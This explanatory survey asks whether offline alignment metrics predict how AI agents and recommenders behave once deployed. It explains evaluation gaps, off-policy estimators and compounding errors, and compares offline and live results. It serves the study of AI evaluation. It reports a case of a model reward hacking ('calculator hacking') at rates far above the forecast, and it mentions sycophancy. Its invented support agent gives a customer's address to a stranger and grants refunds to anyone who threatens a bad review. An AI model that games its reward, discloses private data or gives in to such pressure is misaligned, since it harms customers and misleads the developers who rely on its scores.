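# Do offline alignment metrics predict how an AI agent behaves once deployed?

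## What are offline alignment metrics, and what would it mean for one to predict deployment?

An offline alignment metric is a score that developers compute before releasing an AI system to judge whether it will do what its users, its developers and other affected people want. The score can come from recorded data, a fixed list of test questions or a simulation, but the system does not act on the real world. Developers use the score to choose between versions and to decide whether a version is fit to release. Both uses assume that the score is related to how the system behaves once people depend on it, and that assumption is in doubt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system turns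 out to be.

In an invented example, a shop builds a customer-support agent on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text. Before release, the shop asks the model 500 fixed safety questions, such as whether it would give one customer's address to another, and all its answers are acceptable. The shop then connects the model to the order database, a refund function and an email account, and opens it to the public. In the second week, a man writes that he is collecting a parcel for his sister and has lost her address. The agent looks up the order and sends him the address. The shop had not retrained the model, but none of the 500 questions had included a database to search or a customer with a plausible story.

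### Scores and tests

Many offline metrics measure capability or commercial success rather than alignment. A recommender system (software that picks which films, products or posts to show someone) may be scored on guessing past clicks, a robot on getting a snack bar into a lunch bag, and a language model on passing a medical exam. An alignment metric for the same systems would measure whether people are glad afterwards of what the recommender showed them, whether the robot keeps plastic off a hot stove, and whether the language model tells users they are right when they are wrong. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and eleven other organisations, made this distinction for general-purpose AI. It paired tests of dangerous capabilities with "alignment evaluations", which measure a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm. Much of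 the evidence from recommenders and robots concerns clicks and task success, so it helps show whether offline scores predict live behavior at all, but it is only indirect evidence of whether they predict harm.

A system's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. In a recommender, the policy maps a viewing history to a list of films. In a robot, it maps camera images to motor commands. In a language-model agent, it maps the conversation so far to the next reply or tool call. Deployment is the use of a policy in its real setting, such as a live shop page, a factory floor or a support desk, where it works with actual users, tools or machinery and its actions have real consequences.

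In an open-loop test, the evaluator compares each of the policy's outputs with recorded data, and those outputs don't affect what the policy observes next. In a closed-loop test, each action affects the next observation, either in a simulation or in reality. An A/B test is a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results.

| | Open-loop test | Closed-loop test in simulation | A/B test |
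|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Hide each user's latest purchases and count how many the system would have listed | Let a simulated user react to each list, and build the next list from the reaction | Show half the visitors the new system's lists and compare purchases |
| Robot or car | Compare the planned path with the one a human driver took | Let the system steer through simulated traffic | Install two software versions at random in customers' machines and compare failures |
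| Language model | Put fixed questions and grade each answer | Give the model tools whose results a second model makes up | Send users at random to the old or the new model and compare complaints |

A closed-loop test run in simulation is still offline, although people often use "offline" and "open-loop" as synonyms. In *RoboWorld* (2026), for example, a robot policy chooses an action based on a computer-generated image, a second model generates the image that would follow, and the cycle repeats without any robot moving. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an equivalent test for language models. The agent chooses a tool and an input, and an "emulator" model writes the result, repeating until the agent declares the task complete. A third model then grades the transcript for safety and helpfulness, using a list of potential risks that the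 agent never sees.

A loop can also be partly closed. The driving benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the tested car steer and generates new views for it, but the other vehicles follow recorded paths and do not react to it.

Usage also varies by field. For recommenders, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), offline evaluation typically means withholding part of a log and trying to predict it, on the assumption that accurate predictions correlate with good recommendations. Any such log is limited because it records the situations an earlier system or a human driver encountered, and a new policy will encounter different ones.

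### What a fixed benchmark holds constant

The shop changed two things between test and release, and the model was neither of them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behavior as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. S is the scaffolding, the software around the model, including its standing instructions (the system prompt), memory, access to documents, user interface and tools. C is the context, including who the users are, what they want done and who oversees the work. In the paper's example, two clinics build a medical adviser on identical weights. One clinic passes the patient's question straight to the model. The other makes the model collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a patient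 asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers, while the second declines to commit until it knows more. No test of the weights alone could reveal this difference.

A fixed benchmark (a standard set of test items) usually varies only M. It sets S to a bare prompt, with no memory or tools, and replaces C with an answer key. This lets two laboratories compare models on equal terms, but the score applies to only one value of S and to hardly any C.

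Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence into four levels. Model-level evidence concerns what training put into the weights. Response-level evidence concerns single outputs to fixed inputs, such as whether an answer is true. Interaction-level evidence concerns conduct over a conversation, such as whether the model asks when a request is unclear or keeps track of what the user told it. Deployment-level evidence concerns the whole system inside a workflow, with its rules and overseers. In their audit of 16 benchmarks, most of the evidence was at the response level, and none scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

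S and C can change a model's answers substantially, even when the prompt is identical. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste set prompts into their own accounts, where the product may draw on memory or search history. They also sent the same prompts to the same models with no history attached. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. This is a difference in the variety of answers, not in harm.

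Vishwarupe and colleagues tested scaffolding by giving three models four different system prompts. Two raters, who could not see which prompt was in use, scored from 0 to 2 how much each answer helped the user verify it. A prompt that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00, left GPT-4o's at 0.33, and lowered Llama 4 Scout's from 1.25 to 0.50. Each average comes from only twelve transcripts, so the size of the effects is uncertain, but Claude's rise to the top score on all twelve is unlikely to be due to chance.

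The formula establishes less than the paper's title suggests, at least for forecasting. If S and C are free to vary, a score for M cannot determine B. But a forecast needs only a dependable correlation, which could exist if S and C mattered little or moved every model by about the same amount. The measurements so far are mixed. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models through four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained just 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, which supports using a fixed benchmark. Yet on the same questions about sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts), a scaffold that splits a task among several model calls and merges the answers lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

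Opposite shifts are the damaging kind because they can reverse a ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models by task success on the same tasks are under different scaffolds. Reliability, which is higher when the rankings are more alike, was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, and 0.151 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. So whether a ranking holds when the scaffold changes depends heavily on the benchmark.

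### Four things "predict" can mean

People who say a test predicts deployment may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

They may mean that the metric predicts the direction of a change. The shop is about to replace its agent with a new version and wants to know whether leaks of private data will become more or less common. Directional accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct when based on an offline test. Random guessing would get half of them right on average.

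People who say a metric predicts deployment may mean that it ranks several systems in the same order as their deployed behavior does. This requires the metric to get the direction of the difference right for every pair of systems. It is what robotics researchers mostly check when they compare a simulator with reality.

Predicting a rate is a stronger claim, for example that the agent will leak data in 3 of every 100,000 conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this the most ambitious measure of success, since accurate rates also show the direction. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, their OpenAI study, compared forecasts with what later happened in ChatGPT. The shop's 500 questions support only a very loose rate. Zero failures in 500 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 leaks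 a day at 10,000 daily conversations. That bound holds only if the questions were a random sample of what customers write, which they were not.

Last, people may mean that the agent won't fail in a way nobody thought to test for. There is no pair of numbers to compare here, so Williams and colleagues freeze a list of known misbehaviors before release, then check whether an audit of real traffic turns up an important kind that isn't on it. To make the claim testable, they also had to set a minimum rate. They hypothesized in advance that no new misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above roughly 3 cases per 100,000, so rarer ones could still occur without contradicting the hypothesis.

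### A worked example

Suppose the shop has three versions of its agent. It measures how often each one discloses private data in an offline test, then deploys all three and measures the same rate again.

| Version | Offline rate per 100,000 conversations | Live rate per 100,000 conversations | Offline rank | Live rank | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 10x |
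| Birch | 8 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 10x |
| Cedar | 20 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 10x |

Rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures put the same systems in the same order. Spearman's version, for n systems without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Every d in the table is 0, so ρ = 1, a perfect result. If the offline test had swapped Ash and Birch, the differences would be 1, 1 and 0, and ρ would be 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. With so few systems a perfect score is also cheap. A test that ordered three versions at random would get them all right one time in six; with eight, one time in 40,320.

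Multiplicative error is the predicted rate divided by the actual rate, or the inverse, whichever is larger. For Ash it is max(3/30, 30/3) = 10, and it is also 10 for the other two. The error is infinite if one count is zero, so Williams and colleagues first replace each rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases in N conversations.

Pearson correlation, which is computed on the rates themselves, also misses the error. It measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and in the table it is 1 because each live rate is ten times the offline one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a paper on robot simulators, uses it to compare simulated scores with real ones.

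The same paper uses a third measure, mean maximum rank violation. For each system, it takes the largest gap in real rates between that system and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across systems. A perfect score is zero. This works well for robot success rates, where a gap can be half the scale, but it would work badly for the shop. If the test had swapped Ash and Birch, the measure would be about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks almost perfect, even though the shop would have picked a version that leaks data nearly three times as often.

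*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) ranked eight robot policies correctly by task success in generated video, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, an error on the side of caution. Williams and colleagues erred in the other direction by underestimating an unwanted behavior. They forecast that the model GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behavior that earns reward in training without doing what the developers wanted). The live rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

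The shop could use its metric to choose Ash over the other two, or to drop Cedar before spending money on a live trial. Recommender companies commonly use offline scores to drop weak candidates before a live trial. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes a process in which cheap offline estimates narrow the list of candidates and a live experiment decides among the rest.

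The shop could not use the offline leak rate to enforce a limit. If it refuses to release any version that leaks data in more than 50 of every 100,000 conversations, all three versions pass offline, but only Ash passes live. The shop also could not use the offline rate to compare Ash with anything outside the test. Suppose its human staff leak data in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. Ash's offline rate is a third of the staff's, but its live rate is three times theirs. Multiplying the offline rates by ten would correct both errors, but the shop learns that factor only after going live, and results from three versions cannot show that the next version will have the same one.

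The table covers only one behavior. If Ash also grants a refund to anyone who threatens a bad review, and nobody thought to count refunds, none of the measures of agreement above would change.

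## Why can a system that scores well on recorded data behave differently when it acts?

Each of the shop's three agents leaked private data ten times as often in live use as in offline tests. Such a gap can appear even when the test is careful and the records are accurate. Records contain results only for actions that the old system took. An early mistake can lead the new system into situations that the records don't contain. People also change their behavior once they meet the new system.

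### Results of actions that the old system did not take

Suppose the shop's website shows each visitor one of two offers. The old policy picked offer A for 900 of the last 1,000 visitors, and 5% of them bought it. It picked offer B for the other 100, and 8% bought it. The shop is considering a new policy that would pick B 90% of the time. The log's overall success rate, 5.3%, describes the old mix of offers, and nobody knows what the 900 visitors who saw A would have done with B. Off-policy evaluation is the problem of estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under another policy.

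The usual solution gives more weight to the rows that the new policy would produce more often. Let x be what the system observes about a visitor, a the action it takes and r the result (here 1 for a sale and 0 for none). Write π₀(a|x) for the old policy's probability of choosing a after observing x, and π(a|x) for the new policy's. The new policy's true average result is

V = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) · r(x,a) ]

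where r(x,a) is the average result of action a for visitors like x, and E is the average over visitors. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a|x) changes nothing:

V = E[ Σₐ π₀(a|x) · (π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) · r(x,a) ]

This is now an average over the old policy's choices, which is what the log contains. Putting the n logged rows in place of that average gives the inverse-propensity estimator ("propensity" is the old policy's probability of the action):

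V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)) · rᵢ

In the example, each A row has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and each B row has a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The 45 sales of A contribute 5 and the 8 sales of B contribute 72, so the estimate is 77/1,000, or 7.7%.

The division works only if the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same situation, so π₀(a|x) must be above zero wherever π(a|x) is. If this overlap condition holds and the recorded probabilities are right, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many logs.

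A single log can still mislead. One more sale of B would have raised the estimate by 0.9 percentage points, and one more sale of A by only 0.01. The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision. For weights w it is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 8,111 ≈ 123

so the 1,000 rows are worth about as much as a live trial of the new policy on 123 visitors. A 95% interval around the estimate runs from roughly 2.9% to 12.5%, and the shop cannot tell whether the new policy would beat the old one's 5.3%. The formula is an approximation. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, derives it by treating the spread of the results as unrelated to the weights. That costs little here, since a calculation without the shortcut gives 119.

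The probabilities must also reflect whatever the old policy based its choices on. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with records of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But doctors had mostly chosen the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are easier to treat. Surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Weighting patients using the probability of their treatment given the size of their stone reverses the overall result, to about 83% if everyone had surgery and 78% if everyone had the other procedure. This correction was possible only because the hospital had recorded stone size.

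Random choice removes the problem, because no hidden reasons influence a random draw. Bottou and colleagues tried this on Microsoft's search engine Bing. For five weeks, the system randomly varied the minimum score an ad needed for a prominent position, multiplying it by a number usually between 0.52 and 1.74. From 22 million result pages, they estimated what would have happened with a minimum about 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results of a live test of that setting over the same weeks. This is good evidence that the method works for ads shown, clicks and revenue, though the study did not measure harm. The estimates became much less certain for settings outside the range the random draws had covered.

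Many deployed systems don't draw their actions this way. Jeunen (2019) points out in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems* that the weights are useless in practice if either policy always picks the same action in a given situation. Recommender developers also often don't know the old policy's probabilities.

When overlap fails completely, the estimator counts the missing results as zero. Suppose the new policy picks A 5% of the time, B 45% of the time, and C, a new offer that the old policy never showed, the other 50%. The estimate is 3.85% whether nobody buys C or everybody does. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that the estimate falls short by exactly the amount that actions missing from the log would contribute to the new policy's average result.

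The estimate gives a score of 0 to every action the old system never took. This makes a new policy look worse than it is if the score measures sales, but it can make the policy look better than it is if the score measures harm. If a developer records −1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, 0 is the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with scores between −1 and 0, in which a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's actions are missing from the log, and each would score −1, its estimated average is also −0.1. A developer who relied on the estimate might release the bad policy, even with unlimited data.

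### Adding a model of the results

A developer can fill the gaps by training a model, r̂(x,a), to predict the result of any action for any visitor, and then averaging its predictions over the actions that the new policy would take. This "direct method" is less noisy than weighting, but errors in the model pass straight into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them:

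V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ,a) + (π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)) · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that, when the old policy stays fixed, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average of (1 − ρ) · Δ over the new policy's actions. Δ is the error in the model's prediction, and ρ is the true propensity divided by the one the developer used. The bias is therefore zero if either the predictions are right (Δ = 0) or the propensities are right (ρ = 1).

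The table shows the three methods applied to offers A and B. In this example, the true success rates are 5% for A and 8% for B, so the right answer is 7.7%. The model is correct about A, and the true propensity of B is 10%.

| Model's prediction for B | Propensity used for B | Direct method | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 8% | 20% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 7.7% |
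| 6% | 20% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 18.5% | 29.3% | −24.7% |

In the third row both inputs are wrong, but the doubly robust estimate is still the closest. *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators* (Waernbaum and Pazzagli, 2017) concludes more generally that the doubly robust estimate tends to have less bias than weighting alone if the model of the results is only moderately wrong.

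In the last row, both errors are large, and their product makes the estimated success rate negative, which is impossible. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, call this "double fragility". In their simulations with both inputs wrong, the doubly robust estimate was considerably further off than either of the simpler estimates. They propose keeping it between those two, which guards against the worst cases but cannot correct bad inputs. In the last row, the constrained estimate would be 18.5%, still more than twice the right answer.

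When developers chose the old system's actions at random, they know the propensities exactly, and the doubly robust method's benefit is greater precision. Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine public datasets by hiding the results of all but one randomly chosen action per row, then comparing each estimate with the full data. Weighting and the doubly robust method were unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method was much more biased.

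If offer C never appears in the log, neither weighting nor double robustness can extract any information about it. The doubly robust estimate for C is then just the model's prediction, with no recorded outcomes to correct it. The analysis by Dudík and colleagues also assumes that new situations arise independently of the system's earlier actions and that an action keeps producing the same results over time. These assumptions are reasonable when a visitor sees one offer and leaves, but much less so when customers come back or an agent works through a long task.

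### Errors that compound

Suppose the shop's agent is processing a return and opens the wrong order at step three. Everything it reads from then on concerns another customer, so its later actions may be wrong even if each is sensible given what it has read. An open-loop test would not reveal this, because the evaluator supplies the correct order at every step, whatever the agent did before.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed this effect for policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a policy's action differs from the expert's with probability e in situations the expert encountered, and a run lasts T steps. The policy makes eT mistakes on average on recorded inputs, but can make on the order of eT² when it acts for itself. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1 mistakes per run on the recording and up to about 10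 when the policy acts.

To see where the square comes from, suppose that after one mistake, every later step is wrong too. At each step, the chance of a first mistake is about e, and that mistake spoils the remaining steps, on average half the run. Over T steps, this adds up to about eT²/2, or 5 mistakes. The exact average is 4.9, all from the roughly 9.5% of runs that go wrong at some point. In a 1,000-step task, the policy would average one mistake per run on the recorded data and 368 when acting.

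The eT² ceiling comes from a worst-case proof, but quadratic growth does occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites the case of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. At e = 0.001, the program makes 0.1 mistakes per 100 items if it is given the correct previous item each time. If it uses its own previous output instead, the paper's formula gives 4.7 mistakes per 100 items.

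Growth can also stay proportional to T if mistakes are recoverable within a few steps and the policy has learned what to do in the situations its own mistakes create. Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger, to teach this. The policy acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the developer adds those examples to the training data and repeats the process. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) asks whether the disadvantage of learning from fixed recordings is fundamental.

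The score on recorded data does not show whether a policy recovers from its mistakes. A policy that corrects itself immediately makes 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps, and one that never does makes 4.9, yet both match the expert 99.9% of the time on the recording. Measuring the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches would distinguish them, but that requires a closed-loop test.

Weighting the log helps little with long tasks, because the weights multiply at each step. Suppose the shop makes five offers in a row to each visitor, choosing each one independently with the same probabilities as before. The new policy would show B all five times to 59% of visitors. The old policy would have done so for one visitor in 100,000, and each such visitor would have a weight of 59,049. Matching the precision of a live trial on 1,000 visitors would take a log of about 35 million visitors.

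### People who respond to the system

Even a policy that never makes a copying error can change the people it deals with. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

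They write D(θ) for the data that people generate when a model with parameters θ is in use. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that its own use generates:

PR(θ) = average error of θ on D(θ)

An offline test measures the new model's average error on data that people generated while the old model was in use. This matches the new model's average error after deployment if people would behave the same way under either model.

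One of the paper's toy examples can be read as a traffic forecast. A navigation app publishes a probability that a certain road will be jammed. Drivers avoid the road when the forecast is above ½, so it stays clear, and take it when the forecast is below ½, so it jams. If the current forecast is 0, the road jams every day, and a developer who fits a new forecast to the recorded data will choose 1. The new forecast has no error on that data, but once released it is wrong every day. Retraining on the new data brings back 0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The best forecast in live use is ½, which scores poorly on the data recorded under either 0 or 1.

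Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if people respond weakly enough, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error function. They also ran a simulation based on real credit records, in which simulated applicants altered details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

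A model that has converged fits the data its own use produces, but it may not be the best model available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that predictions can agree statistically with the outcomes they cause and still have the highest possible performative risk.

More accurate predictions can also lead a system to make decisions that worsen its results. Bottou and colleagues considered a new model that would better predict whether people click on the second ad on a Bing page, and so would do better on a test of predictive accuracy. They reasoned from click data that the new model would lower the estimated chance of a click for second ads on pages for commercial searches. The auction would then move many of those ads to a less visible position, and Bing would probably lose clicks and money.

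Users' slower reactions are harder to capture. Bottou and colleagues note that too many irrelevant ads can teach people to ignore ads or drive them to another search engine. Their estimates explicitly leave out such reactions. The live test that confirmed the estimates left them out too, because the researchers randomly assigned each page view, rather than each user, to a version, so one person could see both. The close match therefore supports the estimates of immediate effects, but doesn't show what users would do after months with the new setting.

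The shop could have the same problem with Ash, the version that grants a refund to anyone who threatens a bad review. Hardly anyone makes such a threat in last year's conversations, because it didn't work on the old agent. Once a customer posts the trick online, threats can quickly become more common, and the shop would then pay more refunds because of a weakness that barely affected Ash's offline score.

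### Why a larger log does not close the gap

Recording more visitors reduces random noise. With 10,000 visitors in the same proportions, the effective sample size for offers A and B rises from 123 to about 1,230, and the margin of error falls from 4.8 percentage points to 1.5. With that much data, the shop could tell that the new policy would probably outsell the old one.

The number of rows for offer C, however, stays at zero. If the new policy picks C half the time, its true success rate could be anywhere from 3.85% to 53.85%, and a billion more rows from the old policy would not narrow that range. Bottou and colleagues calculate one margin of error for the limited number of rows and another for situations that the old system rarely or never produced. When the second margin is large, they recommend changing how the system collects data instead of collecting more in the same way. For the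 shop, that would mean showing C to a small random share of visitors.

For long tasks, a larger recording of the expert measures e more precisely but still omits the situations that the policy's mistakes would create. Training on more demonstrations can lower e, though. At e = 0.0001, a policy that never recovers makes about 0.5 mistakes in 100 steps instead of 4.9. But the figure on recorded inputs falls to 0.01, so the recording still understates the mistakes by a factor of about 50. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) constructs tasks in which a learner cannot avoid compounding errors.

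A longer record of customers who have dealt only with the old agent shows more precisely how people treat that agent. It can even make the shop overconfident, because each added month shrinks the margin of error around Ash's refund rate, although the customers who will exploit the new agent have not yet dealt with it.

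## Do offline scores of recommender systems predict live results?

Recommender systems offer the most direct check on offline scores, because a company can show a new version to thousands of people within days and compare the results with its forecast. Offline scores nearly always identified the better system in some published comparisons, but ranked systems in the wrong order in others. Nearly all of these studies measured clicks, purchases or browsing rather than harm, and a click is only a rough sign that a recommendation helped the user.

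### Scoring a list against hidden choices

In the standard offline test, the evaluator hides some of each person's past choices and checks how many of them the system recommends. Recall@20, for example, is the share of hidden items that appear in the system's top 20 recommendations.

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) also gives more credit for hidden items near the top of the list. An item in position j earns its relevance y divided by a discount that grows with j:

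DCG = Σⱼ yⱼ / log₂(1 + j)

In the simplest version, y is 1 for a hidden item and 0 for anything else, so a hit is worth 1 in first place, 0.631 in second and 0.5 in third. Suppose a customer bought a kettle and a tent, and the evaluator hides both purchases. The system lists a lamp, the kettle and the tent, in that order. Its DCG is 0 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 1.131. The best possible list puts the two purchases first, for a DCG of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. Normalized DCG (NDCG) is the list's DCG divided by the best possible DCG, which here is 1.131 / 1.631 = 0.69. Swapping the lamp and the kettle would raise NDCG to 0.92 but leave Recall@3 at 100%.

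Normalizing puts every customer's score on the same scale, from 0 to 1, but it can change which system scores higher. For example, a second customer might have bought only one item. System A gives the first customer the list above and ranks the second customer's item first. System B gives the first customer the best possible list and ranks the second customer's item second.

| | DCG, two purchases | DCG, one purchase | Average DCG | Average NDCG |
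|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.131 | 1.000 | 1.07 | 0.85 |
| System B | 1.631 | 0.631 | 1.13 | 0.82 |

DCG ranks B above A, but NDCG ranks A above B. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) proved that such reversals can happen and compared both metrics with live results on a large recommendation platform. A version of DCG that uses the same kind of weighting as the inverse-propensity estimator closely followed live results over time, and NDCG did not. Between versions of the system, both metrics pointed in the right direction, but DCG could be more sensitive to real improvements.

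### Where offline scores misled

Beel and Langer (2015), in *A Comparison of Offline Evaluations, Online Evaluations, and User Studies*, studied Docear, a free program in which researchers organize papers and notes. Its recommender chose at random whether to match papers to the terms in a user's notes, match them to the citations there, or show a fixed list of works on academic writing. For the offline test, Beel and Langer removed the paper each user had added most recently and checked whether the recommender put it in its top ten. The live test covered 430,893 recommendations to 4,700 users, some of whom also rated what they received.

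| Method | Hidden paper in top ten | Live recommendations clicked | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 6.21% | 6.53% | 2.91 |
| Citations | 0.41% | 5.25% | 2.48 |
| Fixed list | 0.03% | 4.11% | 2.10 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every column, though that is weak evidence with so few methods. The sizes of the gaps between them differ greatly. Matching terms scored 15 times as high as matching citations offline, but it drew only 24% more clicks. A developer who used the offline score to drop weak candidates would have dropped two methods that users found reasonably useful. Beel and Langer also varied other settings, such as how many terms the recommender used, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between NDCG and click-through (the share of recommendations that people click). NDCG correlated more strongly with users' ratings, at 0.67.

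Florent Garcin and colleagues found a sharper conflict in 2014 on the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch. According to *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023), the systems that led offline lost their advantage with live readers, while a system that recommended random articles did significantly better live than offline. Garcin's team attributed the lost advantage to those systems' tendency to recommend popular articles. A follow-up study, *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015), cites the 2014 work for the stronger claim that the order of systems by offline accuracy can be the exact reverse of their order by live click-through.

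Peska and Vojtas (2018), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, scored a much wider range of candidates, 800 variants of a recommender for a Czech travel agency, on 18 offline metrics. They picked 12 variants with scores close to the best or worst on these metrics and divided the site's visitors among them for a month. Among newcomers, variants with a higher NDCG tended to get more clicks. The relationship weakened among visitors who had looked at more tours, and turned negative for those who had looked at 16 or more. Peska and Vojtas suspect that these visitors had already seen the obvious choices.

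Their published results for visitors with one to five earlier views give a rank correlation of about 0.35 between NDCG and click-through, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 12 variants. Two variants that recommended tours with similar attributes to those a visitor had viewed both had an NDCG of 0.21, but visitors clicked on 1.12% of the recommendations from one and 0.56% from the other, the best and worst results of the test. The main difference between them was that the second mostly avoided tours the visitor had already seen. The whole test produced only 928 clicks, so the individual rates are noisy, but the share of recommended tours that people visited later shows a similar gap (2.18% against 0.92%).

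Peska and Vojtas then fitted a formula that predicts live results from the offline metrics and used it to choose new candidates from the 800. In a second live test, visitors clicked on 0.69% of the new candidates' recommendations and 0.64% of the previous winner's. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Where offline scores agreed with live tests

The best result for offline metrics comes from Amazon's product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models by interleaving, a live test that merges two rankings into one list and measures which of them contributes more purchases. It also scored the models on 36 offline metrics, using about two million recent searches. The live test had a statistically significant winner for 101 pairs, and the best offline metrics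 picked that winner for 98 of them (97%). They also agreed with the live test on 9 of the other 13 pairs, where the live result could itself be wrong, which brings the total to 107 of 114.

The 97% depends on what the evaluator counts as relevant. The best metrics used actual purchases. When Wang and colleagues replaced these with estimated purchase probabilities for each product, agreement fell to between 62% and 78%. Random noise cannot explain the drop. With the estimated probabilities, the difference in NDCG was statistically significant for at least 99% of all possible pairs of models, about as many as with actual purchases, so the results were stable even though they were often wrong. The study also tested only whether offline and live results changed in the same direction, so it does not show whether a large offline gain brings a large gain in sales.

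The RecSys Challenge 2017, a job recommendation contest, also had an offline phase followed by a live one. According to Peska and Vojtas, most of the invited teams kept up their offline performance in the live phase.

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), Krauth, Dean and colleagues tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. NDCG was correlated with the average rating of recommended items in all six, but beyond a certain point, further gains in NDCG brought little improvement in ratings. The "online" results were also simulated, with formulas generating the users' ratings, so they show how feedback between users and recommenders can affect a metric, but not how often this happens with real people.

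The ranking of the recommenders also changed with the amount of starting data. Bayesian matrix factorization was among the best methods when it started with 100,000 ratings, but with 1,000 it ended up worse than a simpler related method that it had previously matched or beaten. In another comparison, a recommender that always chose the most popular items had almost the same NDCG as one that chose at random. The two also performed alike once deployed if users' tastes were fixed. But if users came to like a topic by seeing more of it, the popularity recommender did much better, because it concentrated on a few topics and made users fonder of them.

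### Why the studies disagree

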